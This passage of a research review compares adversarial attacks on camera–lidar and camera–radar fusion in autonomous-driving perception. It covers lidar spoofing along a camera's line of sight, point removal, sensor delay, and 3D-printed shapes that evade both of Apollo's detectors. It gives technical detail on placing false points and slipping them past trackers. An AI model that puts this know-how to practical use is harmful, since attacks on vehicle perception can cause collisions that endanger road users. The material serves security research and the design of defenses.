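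The attack success rate also depends on how the researchers simulated the lidar data. For an altered cone against BEVFusion-MIT, it fell from 82% to 59% when they copied the cone's current lidar points into the earlier sweeps instead of recomputing them.

BEVFormer, which uses only cameras, was the easiest to fool by changing colors. Under the same small limit on color changes, the cone's score fell by 87% in BEVFormer, 76% in DeepInteraction and 15% in BEVFusion-MIT. Lidar therefore gave DeepInteraction little protection against this attack. It does seem to have protected BEVFusion-MIT, but Cui and colleagues tested a single object at close range, and only digitally. The road patch, another camera attack, had also done a lot of harm to BEVFusion-MIT.

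## The same lidar attack on different fusion designs

An attacker can also corrupt only the lidar data, through spoofing. Hallyburton and colleagues ran the same spoofing attacks on seven published detectors trained on KITTI. PointPillars, PointRCNN and PIXOR use only lidar. Frustum PointNets and Frustum ConvNet are cascades, and AVOD and EPNet are feature-level networks. None of the seven uses late fusion.

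Few studies compare the same lidar attack on different fusion designs. In *SoK*, Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on driving perception and found that most target a single sensor and only a few target the fusion of several.

### False points that disagree with the camera

The simpler attack, which Hallyburton and colleagues call naive, ignores what the camera records. It inserts 10 to 200 lidar points, taken from partly hidden cars in KITTI, into another scene, typically 5 to 8 meters in front of the vehicle. An attempt succeeds if the detector reports a car that isn't there.

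With 60 or more points, the naive attack succeeded consistently against all three lidar-only detectors. Frustum PointNets, Frustum ConvNet and AVOD generally detected the false car less than 5% of the time. In the two Frustum models, which are cascades, the image detector probably finds no car in that direction, so the false points never reach the lidar stage. AVOD does process the points, but the matching part of the image shows an empty road.

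EPNet remained vulnerable even though it also uses the camera. Hallyburton and colleagues attribute this to its high rate of false detections. A detector that reports objects on weak evidence is easier to fool. Without any attack, nearly 40% of the objects EPNet reports on KITTI do not exist, and it reports 2.2 times as many false objects as AVOD.

These results support the common view that fusion is a defense, but only against attacks like the naive one, which is not adaptive because it ignores the camera.

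### A direction without a distance

The stronger attack exploits the fact that a single camera measures direction and not distance. Let a point lie *X* meters to the side of the camera, *Y* meters below it and *Z* meters ahead. A camera with focal length *f* records the point at the image position

$$u = \frac{fX}{Z}, \qquad v = \frac{fY}{Z}$$

Multiplying *X*, *Y* and *Z* by the same number leaves *u* and *v* unchanged, so every point on a line of sight lands on the same pixel, whether it is 20 or 50 meters away.

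A 2D box around a car thus corresponds to a frustum, the widening region of space that Frustum PointNets searches for lidar points. Suppose a car 1.8 meters wide is 25 meters ahead and exactly fills its box. The frustum is 2.3 meters wide at 32 meters, so a false car at that distance fits inside the box. At 15 meters the frustum is only 1.1 meters wide, too narrow for a whole car, but a small cluster of false points still fits.

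In a frustum attack, the attacker places false points within this region, in front of a real car or behind it, so they appear consistent with the image. A cascade passes them to its lidar stage together with the real car's points. EPNet looks up image features for each lidar point by projecting it into the image, so the false points receive the real car's features. AVOD similarly looks up image features for whole candidate boxes. The attacker needs to know only the car's approximate position. A random cluster of points worked about as well as a copy of a car's outline.

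In a test with a real scanner, the researchers placed the spoofer behind a car and moved the false cluster to different distances along the line of sight. The scanner and the spoofer were both stationary, so the test does not show that an attacker could keep the laser aimed at a moving vehicle.

The geometry might work less well against detectors that estimate distance from the image. Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion, for example, would place the real car's image features at 25 meters if its estimate were accurate, and they would not support false points at 40 meters. Hallyburton and colleagues did not test such a detector.

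### Some placement works on nearly every car

The large test used every car in the KITTI validation set that the detector had found without an attack. For each car, the researchers simulated between 2 and 200 false points, at distances from 10 meters in front of the car to 30 meters behind it. This produced about 11 million attempts per detector and more than 75 million in all. The attempts reuse the same cars many times and KITTI is a small dataset, so the total makes the test seem broader than it was.

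Hallyburton and colleagues call a target attackable if at least one combination of number and distance succeeds. For false objects, close to 100% of targets between 15 and 60 meters away were attackable in six of the seven detectors. In the seventh, Frustum ConvNet, the share dipped between 40 and 60 meters.

A target can be attackable even if most attempts on it fail. If each of *n* attempts succeeded independently with probability *q*, the chance of at least one success would be

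$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, 200 attempts per target would succeed at least once on about 98% of targets. Real attempts are not independent, since neighboring placements tend to succeed or fail together, but the example shows that most targets can be attackable even when the success rate per attempt is low. A black-box attacker doesn't know in advance which placement will work, although one who can keep adjusting the laser has many chances to find one.

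The fusion models' result of under 5% is the share of attempts that succeeded, while the result of nearly 100% is the share of targets on which at least one attempt succeeded. The naive attack also placed its points much closer to the vehicle. Using the line of sight clearly helps the attacker, but the gap between these two figures overstates how much.

Results for fixed placements better indicate what an attacker could expect. Against AVOD, the success rate rose with the false object's distance from the real car and with the number of false points, until extra points added little. Placements very close to the real car mostly failed against every detector, because the false object and the real one merged into a single detection.

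The pattern was different for missed objects. At 35 meters, a suitable placement could hide about half of the cars from every detector except EPNet, which missed fewer. EPNet was the fusion model most easily fooled by naive false objects, but it was also the hardest to hide cars from. Its tendency to report objects on weak evidence could explain both results, as with the trade-off between precision and recall. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false objects were easier to produce overall and worked over a wider range of placements.

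Existing defenses did little to protect the fusion models. CARLO rejects a detected object if too many laser points appear to pass through it, but more than 99% of successful frustum attacks on each fusion model got past it. When the false car is behind a real one, the real car blocks the laser beams that would otherwise pass through the false car. ShadowCatcher, which checks whether a detected object casts a normal lidar shadow, stopped 42% of the successful attacks on Frustum PointNets and about 10% of those on EPNet. However, it also rejected 64% to 97% of the real objects that the four fusion models detected.

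### Moving a car instead of adding one

Frustum PointNets outputs only one 3D box for each 2D box, so a false car in the frustum replaces the real one and the car's detected position shifts (a translation).

In one example, the attacker added a random cluster of 20 points 7 meters behind a real car, which was 25 meters away and had 238 lidar points on it. Frustum PointNets put its box around the cluster, so the detector evidently does not just box the object with more points. In another example, 65 false points moved a car's reported distance from 16 meters to 20, 24 or 27 meters, depending on where the attacker placed the points.

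A translation counts as both a false object and a missed one, so the two success rates for this cascade include some of the same events. A detector without the one-box limit can report both the false car and the real one, which is less dangerous if the false car is farther away.

Driving software normally tracks objects over several frames, which can filter out a single wrong position. But the same team sustained the attack long enough to mislead a tracker and Baidu Apollo.

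### Differences within each fusion class

The last column of the table ranks the detectors by the average minimum number of points that produced a false object. That average was generally below 20, and with the best placement two points could be enough.

| Detector | Design | Naive attack | Targets attackable with a false object, 15–60 m | Targets that can be hidden, 35 m | Points needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
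| PointPillars | Lidar only | Usually succeeds with 60 or more points | Near 100% | About half | Fewest |
| PointRCNN | Lidar only | Usually succeeds with 60 or more points | Near 100% | About half | Fewest |
| PIXOR | Lidar only | Usually succeeds with 60 or more points | Near 100% | About half | More |
| Frustum PointNets | Cascaded | Generally under 5% | Near 100% | About half | Most, at middle distances |
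| Frustum ConvNet | Cascaded | Generally under 5% | Near 100%, lower at 40–60 m | About half | More |
| AVOD | Feature-level | Generally under 5% | Near 100% | About half | More |
| EPNet | Feature-level | Still vulnerable | Near 100% | Fewer | Fewest |

Against naive attacks, having a camera mattered more than how the detector used it. Both cascades and AVOD resisted. EPNet gave the opposite result even though it belongs to the same fusion class as AVOD, so fusion class alone does not predict resistance.

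The frustum attack results are too close to 100% to rank the classes. When nearly every target is attackable, the results don't distinguish a detector that fails on most placements from one that fails on only a few. The number of points the attack needs varies more between detectors, but the differences don't follow class. Frustum ConvNet (cascaded), AVOD (feature-level) and PIXOR (lidar only) formed a middle group, and EPNet was closer to PointPillars and PointRCNN than to AVOD.

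With only two fusion models per class, one unusual network could produce even a clear difference between the class averages. There is stronger evidence that a false object consistent with the camera image removes much of the protection the camera gave against naive spoofing.

### Removing the real points

Lasers can also delete lidar points. *You Can't See Me* (Cao, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2022) describes an attack that creates false echoes so close to the scanner that the sensor or the driving software discards them as invalid. Because the false echoes are stronger than the genuine ones, the genuine points disappear too. The attack erases a sector of the scene, and widening it removes more of the target.

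The team simulated this on KITTI recordings of 100 pedestrians and 100 vehicles, 6 to 28 meters away, choosing targets that a detector normally finds with high confidence. They compared Frustum ConvNet, AVOD and the late fusion in Autoware. The Autoware version they tested confirms an object only if its camera and lidar detections overlap by at least 50% in the image. The table gives the percentage of targets detected at each detector's standard overlap requirement.

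| Target and width of the erased sector | Frustum ConvNet | AVOD | Autoware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian, no attack | 73 | 80 | 63 |
| Pedestrian, 2° | 34 | 36 | 41 |
| Pedestrian, 4° | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pedestrian, 8° (all points removed) | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Vehicle, no attack | 72 | 82 | 44 |
| Vehicle, 6° | 37 | 43 | 15 |
| Vehicle, 12° | 15 | 6 | 3 |
| Vehicle, 24° (all points removed) | 6 | 8 | 0 |

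All three designs lost nearly all their detections, and their ranking by the share retained depended on the target. Autoware retained a larger share of its pedestrian detections than the other two with a 2° sector, but a smaller share of its vehicle detections with a 6° sector, about a third compared with roughly half for the others.

Autoware's drop to zero follows from this merging rule, because the lidar detector detects nothing once all the points are gone. The either-detector rule could have kept the camera's detections, so the result does not apply to every form of late fusion.

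The cascade seems to have kept some approximate boxes. Cao and colleagues also averaged the detection rate over overlap requirements from 10% to 90%. With all of a vehicle's points removed, Frustum ConvNet still scored 29% on this measure, AVOD 12% and Autoware zero. The image stage probably still found many of the vehicles, and the lidar stage then fitted boxes to the remaining points in the frustum. An autonomous vehicle could use such a box to detect that something is ahead, but the distance would be unreliable.

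Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack, which adds a small cluster of false points along a line of sight, differs from what *Explainability-Aware Frustum Attack* (2026) calls "frustum-level" attacks, which hide a real object by spoofing a large area.

### Delayed sensor data

An attacker inside the vehicle's network can disrupt fusion without changing any measurement, by delaying one sensor's data so that the detector combines an old frame from that sensor with a current frame from the other. *Sensor Fusion Desynchronization Attacks* (Finkenzeller, Roberts and colleagues, 2025) tested this on four fusion designs in the same four KITTI driving scenes.

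CLOCs merges candidate boxes from a camera detector and a lidar detector, which makes it close to late fusion. EPNet and Frustum ConvNet again represent feature-level and cascaded fusion, and VirConv-L represents input-level fusion. The table shows recall averaged over the four scenes. A car counts as found if the reported and true boxes share more than half of the total volume they cover.

| Detector | No delay | Camera delayed 0.2 s | Lidar delayed 0.2 s | Lidar delayed 1.6 s |
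|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOCs | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Frustum ConvNet | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| EPNet | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| VirConv-L | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The theory can explain why the camera delay affects the designs differently. Frustum ConvNet searches for lidar points where the outdated image shows the car. CLOCs receives a current lidar box and an outdated camera box that no longer match. Its collapse suggests that it behaves much like a rule that requires detections from both sensors. EPNet still has current lidar points and uses the image only for additional features.

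The lidar delay partly tests how accurately a detector places objects. A vehicle driving past parked cars at 30 km/h moves 1.7 meters in 0.2 seconds. If a detector finds a 4-meter car perfectly in the old lidar data, its box is off by 1.7 meters along the car's length and overlaps the true box by only about 41%, so the car counts as missed even though the detector reported it.

Finkenzeller and colleagues conclude that input-level fusion is probably more robust because the network has access to all the raw data. This conclusion is hard to accept without further checks. In 1.6 seconds the same vehicle moves more than 13 meters, so the old lidar data no longer give the right distances, and the image does not measure distance. Yet VirConv-L still found 85% of the cars in a scene of this kind.

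VirConv-L's robustness may come from the virtual 3D points it also uses, which software computes in advance from the image and the lidar together. If the test delayed the original lidar points but left the virtual points unchanged, the attack was incomplete and the network still had current distances.

Another input-level design gave the opposite result. *On the Fragility of Multimodal Perception to Temporal Misalignment in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat et al., 2025) introduces a delay attack called DejaVu and tests it on MVXNet, which attaches image features to lidar data near the start of the network. On KITTI, delaying the lidar by one frame, about 0.1 seconds, cut average precision for cars from 84.1 to 9.7, while delaying the camera had almost no effect.

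They also tested Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion on nuScenes. A one-frame lidar delay reduced its average precision for cars from 88.8 to 30.5, and a one-frame camera delay reduced it by 7.4%. BEVFusion appears more robust than MVXNet to the lidar delay, but the two were tested on different datasets with different scoring rules. On nuScenes, a box 1.5 meters out of place still counts as correct at two of the four distance thresholds, while KITTI scores a box by its overlap with the true box.

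Delaying both sensors by one frame reduced BEVFusion's score to 9.6, so the undelayed camera images had made up for some of the damage when only the lidar was delayed.

Which sensor is more sensitive to delay also depends on the task. In MMF-JDT, a network that detects cars and tracks them over time, a three-frame camera delay lowered tracking accuracy by 73%. When Shahriar and colleagues delayed both sensors by a constant five frames, accuracy fell by only 1.4%, but random delays of up to five frames lowered it by 60.5%. A constant delay keeps the two sensors in sync and the frames in order, which is enough to match cars between frames.

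In a driving simulator, replayed lidar data also caused a vehicle running Autoware to fail to detect an oncoming truck and collide with it. The vehicle had three lidar scanners and used its only camera for traffic lights, so the crash is not evidence about camera–lidar fusion.

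## Late fusion with independent detectors in driving systems

Researchers have tested late fusion mainly by attacking Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system that can be run in a simulator. In one test, false lidar points alone made a simulated vehicle brake for an object that wasn't there. In another, both the camera detector and the lidar detector missed a specially shaped traffic cone, and the vehicle drove into it in all 100 runs.

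### The case for separate detectors

With separate detectors, a patch that ruins the camera detector's results does not change the lidar detector's bounding boxes. Engineers can also test each detector alone, for example by measuring how often the lidar detector misses pedestrians, and they can replace one detector without retraining the other.

*Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) lists this modularity as one of two advantages of merging detections by fixed rules. The other is that rules are easier to debug and interpret than a neural network, and engineers can write safety measures directly into them. For instance, a rule could make the vehicle brake for any object that the lidar detector reports within 10 meters, whatever the camera detector reports. Cao, Wang and colleagues suspect that these advantages explain why both Apollo and Autoware.AI merge by rules,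 even though a network that combines intermediate results may be more accurate.

Separate outputs also make failures easier to trace. After the simulated crashes, Cao and colleagues saw in Apollo's log that both detectors had missed the cone in every frame, which ruled out the merging step as the cause.

But modularity helps attackers too. Autoware.AI included the same lidar detector as Apollo, so an attack on that detector threatens both systems. Engineers may also expect too much of fusion. Khan and colleagues found that researchers who demonstrate an attack on a single sensor often recommend fusion without testing whether it would stop the attack.

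### How Apollo merges camera and lidar objects

Apollo has changed considerably between versions, and Hallyburton and colleagues do not say which one they attacked. Cao and colleagues used version 5.0 in the simulator and detectors from versions 2.5 and 5.5 in other tests. Documentation from several versions describes a similar overall design, but it does not give the exact settings used in either team's tests.

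1. Each sensor has its own detector. Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception* describes the lidar part. The software discards points outside the drivable area of a detailed map, a convolutional network groups the remaining points into objects, and a further step builds a box around each one. False points therefore have to lie on a road or junction to have any effect.
2. The software links detections over time into tracks. In version 3.5, according to *Perception README 3 5*, it does this for each sensor and then fuses the individual tracks into one final list.
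3. The fusion module processes one sensor's data at a time. *How to add a new fusion system*, a guide for Apollo developers, shows that each batch contains a time stamp, a list of objects and the sensor's position in world coordinates. The module needs these to compare objects that different sensors recorded from different places and at different moments.
4. The module matches new objects to existing ones. For a camera box and a lidar box, Khan and colleagues describe a common method, which projects the lidar box into the image and accepts the match if the two boxes overlap enough.
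5. The module combines the evidence and updates the track. Hallyburton and colleagues write that Apollo uses a variation of the Kalman filter, which predicts where an object should be and then corrects the prediction with the new measurement, giving more weight to whichever is less uncertain.

For the evidence, *Apollo 感知模块核心算法详解*, a Chinese guide to the algorithms in Apollo's perception module, names probabilistic fusion with Dempster–Shafer theory. This theory lets engineers treat some of a sensor's evidence as undecided. In the simplest case, each sensor's evidence about an object consists of three numbers that add up to one: *E* for "exists", *N* for "does not exist" and *U* for "unknown". The combined support for the object is

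$$E = \frac{E_1E_2 + E_1U_2 + U_1E_2}{1 - (E_1N_2 + N_1E_2)}$$

The denominator removes the conflicting share of the evidence. The table shows how the result depends on the camera when the lidar detector reports an object with *E* = 0.8 and *U* = 0.2. The numbers are illustrative, not Apollo's.

| Camera evidence | Combined support for the object |
|---|---|
| Matching detection (*E* = 0.8, *U* = 0.2) | 0.96 |
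| No detection, treated as weak evidence (*N* = 0.2, *U* = 0.8) | 0.76 |
| No detection, treated as strong evidence (*N* = 0.9, *U* = 0.1) | 0.29 |

The last two rows describe the same pair of reports. The weak setting keeps camera patches from hiding real cars but lets spoofed lidar objects through, and the strong setting does the reverse. The developer guide also shows a setting for "main sensors", which suggests that Apollo doesn't have to treat all sensors alike.

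### A false object that lasts

Tracking can filter out a false detection that lasts only one frame, so Hallyburton and colleagues tested whether spoofing along the line of sight to a real car could sustain a false track. They built a Kalman tracker that estimates position, velocity and acceleration, and fed it detections from Frustum PointNets five times a second. Frustum PointNets is a cascade, not late fusion, but Apollo and Autoware use similar trackers.

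The tracker accepts a measurement only if it is close enough to the predicted position. If *z* is the difference between the two and *Q* is the covariance the filter expects for that difference, the condition is

$$z^{T}Q^{-1}z \le \tau$$

The team set τ so that 99% of genuine measurements should pass. In one dimension, the tracker then accepts measurements within about 2.6 standard deviations of its prediction, or about 1.3 meters if the standard deviation is half a meter. An attacker can stay within this limit by moving the false points gradually, and each accepted measurement pulls the next prediction in the same direction.

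In the first scenario, the victim waited at a large intersection with another car 35 meters away. The attacker placed a cluster of 65 false points behind that car ten times in two seconds, changing the distance so that a vehicle seemed to accelerate toward the victim. Eight of the ten clusters produced a detection that the tracker accepted. The resulting track predicted a collision in just over a second.

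In the second scenario, the victim follows a car on a highway at the same speed and has a reliable track of it. Five false clusters within one second, each a little farther away, made the car ahead appear to pull away. Adaptive cruise control would speed up in response and close the gap to the real car. Hallyburton and colleagues inferred both dangers from the predicted tracks, and no vehicle acted on those tracks.

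They then attacked Apollo itself in the LGSVL driving simulator, which simulated a 32-beam lidar and a high-definition camera. A target car stood between the victim and the vehicle with the spoofer. They saw no clear way to change the sensor data while the simulator was running, so they recorded a normal drive and added the false points to the recording. They then ran Apollo on it and replayed its control commands in the simulator. At first, Apollo detected only the target car. Once the false points began, it also detected a nearby object, braked hard and stopped in its lane.

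The test shows that lidar spoofing can cause a late-fusion system to brake, but it covers only one scene, and the team reports no success rate. The team also planned to place points behind the target car, but dropped the plan because Apollo could barely perform evasive maneuvers, even when another car was heading straight for it.

The reason Apollo accepted the false object is also uncertain. Its camera detector found the real car throughout, and the false points lay in the same direction. The merging step may have matched the camera's box to the false object, as in the first row of the table, or accepted the lidar object on its own, as in the second. Spoofing an object on an empty road, where no camera box could match it, would help show which explanation is correct.

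### Cheng and colleagues' argument about sensor weights

Cheng and colleagues favor an explanation like the second, since they attribute the attack's success to Apollo's greater reliance on lidar. By the same reasoning, the effect of a camera attack on a late-fusion system depends heavily on how much weight the system gives the camera detector's output.

They argued this but tested no decision-level system. Others could test it by lowering the lidar's weight in Apollo, which should make spoofing harder but camera patches more effective.

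A camera patch could still harm a late-fusion system without hiding an object. The system may rely on the camera for the object's class, and if the patch removes that information, the vehicle might still avoid the object but predict its movement badly.

Late fusion systems can fail differently under attack depending on how they combine detections. The version of Autoware tested under laser attack required camera and lidar boxes to overlap, so it could not accept an object without a lidar detection, and it lost real objects. In Apollo, which also uses late fusion, a lidar detection may have been sufficient, and the system accepted a false object.

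### One object that both detectors miss

If both detectors miss an object, no weighting of their outputs can recover it. Cao and colleagues tried to cause this failure with a single physical object. Using a sticker against the camera and a laser against the lidar would require careful synchronization, so they changed the object's shape, which affects both sensors.

They start with a digital model of an ordinary traffic cone, half a meter wide and one meter high, and insert it into a recorded driving scene. Software computes the lidar points and camera pixels that the cone would produce, and both detectors process them. The method then moves points on the cone's surface to lower both detectors' scores. In simplified form, it solves

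$$\min_{S'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[s_{\text{camera}}(t(S'))+s_{\text{lidar}}(t(S'))+\lambda R(S')\big] \quad \text{subject to } \lVert S'-S\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here *S* is the normal object, *S′* is the altered one, and *s* is a detector's confidence that the object is there. The random rotations and shifts *t* make the attack work from many positions. *R* penalizes surfaces that are hard to print or that extend below the road, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. In the main tests, ε limited each surface point's movement to 2 centimeters along each axis.

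The formula does not include the merging rule. The attacker doesn't need the rule's gradients, because an object that scores low enough in both detectors never reaches the merging step. The attack is therefore adaptive against any merging rule that relies on these two detectors.

The lidar detectors presented a harder problem. They sort points into grid cells and compute values such as the number of points in each cell. Moving a point slightly usually changes nothing, and then the count jumps when the point crosses a boundary, so gradients give no useful direction. Cao and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no test of whether a point is in a cell with a smooth function. For cells of width 1, its value along one axis is

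$$\frac{1}{2}-\frac{1}{2}\tanh\left(\mu\left(|u-u_m|-\frac{1}{2}\right)\right)$$

where *u* is the position of the point, *u*ₘ the center of the cell, and μ sets how sharply the value falls at the boundary. The value is near 1 inside the cell and near 0 outside. In the team's worked example, ordinary interpolation gave a point a value of only 0.504 for the cell that contained it, while the new function gave practically 1.

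They tested three kinds of object in 100 KITTI scenes each, choosing scenes where the system detected the normal version of the object. The object stood 7 meters ahead, about the braking distance at 40 km/h. An attempt counted as a success only if both detectors missed the object. The table gives success rates in percent, and a dash marks combinations they did not test.

| Lidar detector | Camera detector | Traffic cone | Bench | Toy car |
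|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 5.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100 | – | 91 |
| Apollo 5.5 | YOLOv3 | – | 100 | 93 |
| Apollo 2.5 | Apollo 5.5 | 100 | – | 96 |
| Apollo 2.5 | YOLOv3 | – | 100 | 97 |

Random dents of similar average size hid the cone from the Apollo 5.5 detectors in only 8% of scenes. A genetic algorithm, which searches for shapes without gradients, succeeded in 9%, even though it tried twice as many shapes as the main method. If the team had tested only these two methods, Apollo's late fusion would have looked robust. As with the thermal clothing, how robust the system appeared depended on the strength of the optimization.

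The attack worked with small changes and from a range of positions. When changes to the cone were limited to half a centimeter, it evaded both detectors in 76% of scenes. With the usual 2-centimeter limit, it succeeded more than 95% of the time on average at distances between 5 and 35 meters. Toy cars designed for one pair of detectors worked against another pair about 75% of the time, although some of these pairs share a detector.

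The team chose these fairly small objects because they are easy to print and place, so the results do not show that someone could hide a full-sized car in the same way. It is also unclear how much protection the second detector provided. In their defense tests, Cao and colleagues counted a normal object as detected if either detector found it. If they chose the scenes by the same standard, one detector may already have missed the normal object in some of them, so the attack had to fool only the other detector.

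### From printed objects to collisions

Cao and colleagues printed some of their objects to check that the shapes still worked physically. Early in the project, they drove a vehicle with a lidar around a 75-centimeter cube. Apollo 2.5's lidar detector detected an ordinary box in 84 of 99 frames and the altered cube in 1 of 108. The team then lost access to the vehicle, so this experiment tested only the lidar.

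To test both sensors together, the researchers built a model road and printed the adversarial cone at less than a sixth of its real size. Both Apollo 5.5 detectors missed it at 18 of 20 positions, while the system found a normal cone at 19. The attack also succeeded at 17 positions with an older lidar detector that the cone was not designed to fool, but that system found the normal cone at only 16. The positions corresponded to distances of just 3 to 3.5 meters on a real road.

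The driving test used Apollo 5.0 in the LGSVL simulator, on a single-lane road at 30 km/h. The vehicle stopped for a normal cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered cone in all 100. The runs differed slightly in timing and path, so they show only that the attack was reliable in this one situation.

Defenses that left normal detection intact helped only partly. Smoothing the sensor data with a median filter reduced the attack's success rate against the Apollo 5.5 detectors from 100% to 66%, but Cao and colleagues note that an adaptive attacker can bypass such filters. Retraining YOLOv3 on attacked examples reduced the rate for the bench to 69%. The team also suggests adding radar, or more cameras and lidars at other positions, but notes that an object's shape can affect radar too.

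This attack is a counterexample to the main argument for late fusion, and it works without corrupting any shared features. A feature-level network would receive the same camera and lidar data from the altered object, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer deep fusion. Cao and colleagues designed their method for both kinds of fusion but left testing it on neural fusion to future work.

Cui and colleagues' shape attacks on feature-level networks allow only a rough comparison because the scenes and detectors were different. A fair comparison would require running the same camera and lidar detectors once with separate outputs and once as parts of a single network, and optimizing the attack against each version. Neither Cao's team nor Hallyburton's did this.

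### Creating a false object in both sensors

If the merging rule requires both detectors to agree, an attacker who wants the vehicle to brake for a nonexistent object has to fool both. Khan and colleagues propose doing this with an infrared laser that projects a pedestrian-like pattern into the camera and a second device that spoofs matching lidar points. They estimate that the two signals would have to coincide within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. At 30 km/h, a vehicle moves about 40 centimeters in 50 milliseconds.

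Their simulation targets early fusion and does not model the laser hardware. They pasted pedestrians from KITTI into other images and added realistic clusters of lidar points at the matching positions. Separate detectors would probably report these objects too, since each would receive convincing data, but the simulation does not test this. In practice, filters in vehicle cameras block much of the infrared light, and a laser strong enough to get through may overload the sensor instead of producing a recognizable pattern.

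### Fusion designs in open driving software

Any result for Apollo applies only to the version studied. *3D Obstacle Perception* lists only lidar perception, radar perception and the fusion of their results as main components. Version 3.5 also takes data from two front cameras. The developer guide treats the fusion module as replaceable, so a company that builds on Apollo can change the merging rule without changing the detectors.

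The Chinese guide describes a version that has much newer detectors but still uses late fusion. The camera options include BEVFormer and PETR, which combine images from several cameras, and the lidar options include CenterPoint and PointPillars. The guide lists a separate step that merges the results from all the sensors. Cheng and colleagues described Apollo and Autoware.ai as late-fusion systems in 2023, which may not be true of later versions of either.

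This version of Apollo has separate camera and lidar detectors, but the camera detector may combine input from several cameras. BEVFormer builds one overhead map from all the cameras, so a patch in front of one camera could affect features that also depend on neighboring cameras. Cheng and colleagues' patch on a car also worked against BEVFormer. Whether Apollo kept such a car on its final list would depend on how strongly it counted the missing camera detection against the car.

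## Camera–radar fusion under the same perturbations

Shi and colleagues note that cameras and radars are both in mass production, and many vehicles without lidar already carry both. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) applied the same eleven perturbations to five published camera–radar models. They know of no earlier systematic test of this kind. A 2025 poster from the same project, *Robustness Analysis of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion Algorithms Under Adversarial Attacks*, reported the preliminary result that stronger blur consistently made the models perform worse.

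Two of the models, RADIANT and CRN, detect objects. The other three, RC-PDA, Cam&mmWave and a radar version of DORN, estimate the distance of every pixel in a camera image.

### How radar points enter the five models

A radar scan in nuScenes contains only 50 to 80 points, roughly a thousandth of what a lidar records (Singh, Ba and colleagues, *Depth Estimation from Camera Image and mmWave Radar Point Cloud*, 2023). The radar also does not measure height, so a point projected into the image may land on the wrong object. Each model needs a way to match radar points to parts of the image, and most use the image itself to do this.

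Long, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *RADIANT*, start from a complete camera detector and leave its parameters unchanged. It supplies the class, size and orientation of each box, plus a first estimate of its distance. A second network processes the radar points together with some of the camera features, and predicts how far each point lies from the center of its object. The software then matches a radar point to a camera box if both have the same class and lie close together, in the image and in distance. For each match, a small network outputs a confidence α between 0 and 1 in the corrected radar distance *z*ⱼ. The final distance is

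$$z = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\sum_j \alpha_j z_j}{\sum_j \alpha_j} & \text{if at least one } \alpha_j \text{ exceeds a threshold} \\[2ex] z_{\text{camera}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Radar can therefore move a box that the camera has found, but it cannot add or delete one.

CRN is a BEV fusion design that uses radar twice (Kim, Shin and colleagues, 2023, *CRN*). Radar first helps place the image features on the overhead grid. The network spreads these features out once by estimated distance, as Liu and colleagues' BEVFusion does, and once according to where the radar indicates an object, and combines the two results. An attention layer then merges the camera grid with a separate radar grid, weighting each sensor separately at each location. During training, Kim and colleagues randomly removed radar points and whole radar sweeps, so the network had practice with missing radar data.

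*Radar-Camera Pixel Depth Association for Depth Completion* (Long, Morris and colleagues, 2021) describes RC-PDA, a method that uses two networks. For each of 180 pixels around a radar point's projected position, the first network uses the image and the motion between frames to estimate the probability that the pixel shows a surface at the radar point's distance. The software copies that distance to the likely pixels and discards radar points with no likely pixels, which made up about 35% of the points in the team's test. The second network estimates distances for the rest of the image.

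Cam&mmWave, the model of Singh and colleagues, has a similar matching stage but uses a single image and a single radar scan. Its second stage adds radar features *r* to image features *c*:

$$c + \alpha r$$

The network computes the gate α, again between 0 and 1, from the radar distances and the confidence of their matches. It can close the gate when the radar data look unreliable. The image features have no such gate.

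Lo and Vandewalle (2021), in *Depth Estimation from Monocular Images and Sparse Radar*, added radar to DORN, a camera-only network. They combined five radar sweeps and stretched each point into a vertical line from 0.25 to 2 meters above the ground, which raised the average number of image pixels with a radar distance from 205 to 4,510. In the basic version, the image content does not affect where these lines go. Separate networks extract features from the image and the radar, and shared layers turn the concatenated features into distances.

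Lo and Vandewalle call this late fusion, and Zhou and colleagues use the same term. In the terms used here, it is late feature fusion, since neither sensor has a complete model of its own. Zhou and colleagues describe the other four models as middle fusion. RADIANT is a partial exception because its camera detector could run alone, though its radar branch could not.

### One altered sensor at a time

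Zhou and colleagues altered either the camera images or the radar points, never both. Of the eight camera perturbations, three are ordinary blurs (Gaussian, median and bilateral) that imitate dirt on the lens. Four are motion blurs, which an attacker might cause by disturbing the camera's stabilizer with sound. The last imitates an extra lens held in front of the camera. The radar perturbations change the measured distances, add false points or remove real ones.

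The table gives mAP without a perturbation and at the strongest setting of six of the eleven.

| Perturbation | RADIANT | CRN |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.473 → 0.353 |
| Vertical motion blur | 0.363 → 0.272 | 0.473 → 0.354 |
| Extra lens | 0.363 → 0.270 | 0.473 → 0.366 |
| Radar distances wrong by 200% | 0.380 → 0.365 | 0.575 → 0.530 |
| 70% of radar points removed | 0.380 → 0.370 | 0.575 → 0.559 |
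| False radar points, 50% added | 0.380 → 0.372 | 0.575 → 0.537 |

Gaussian blur cost both detectors about 25% of their score. The worst radar perturbation cost RADIANT 4% and CRN 8%.

The camera and radar tests have different starting scores, probably because they used different versions of the models. RADIANT's 0.363 in the camera tests matches the published validation score of a version built on the camera detector FCOS3D, while its 0.380 in the radar tests matches the test-set score of a version built on PGD, a better detector. Each loss is therefore meaningful only relative to its own starting score. Very small changes may not mean much, since adding 10% false radar points slightly raised both models' scores, to 0.386 and 0.582.

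### Why wrong radar data did so little harm

Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to how these models use each sensor. Camera images are dense and supply most of the features, so a large change in them dominates the fused result. Radar points are few, and the models filter them, match them to the image and weight them by confidence before they affect the result.

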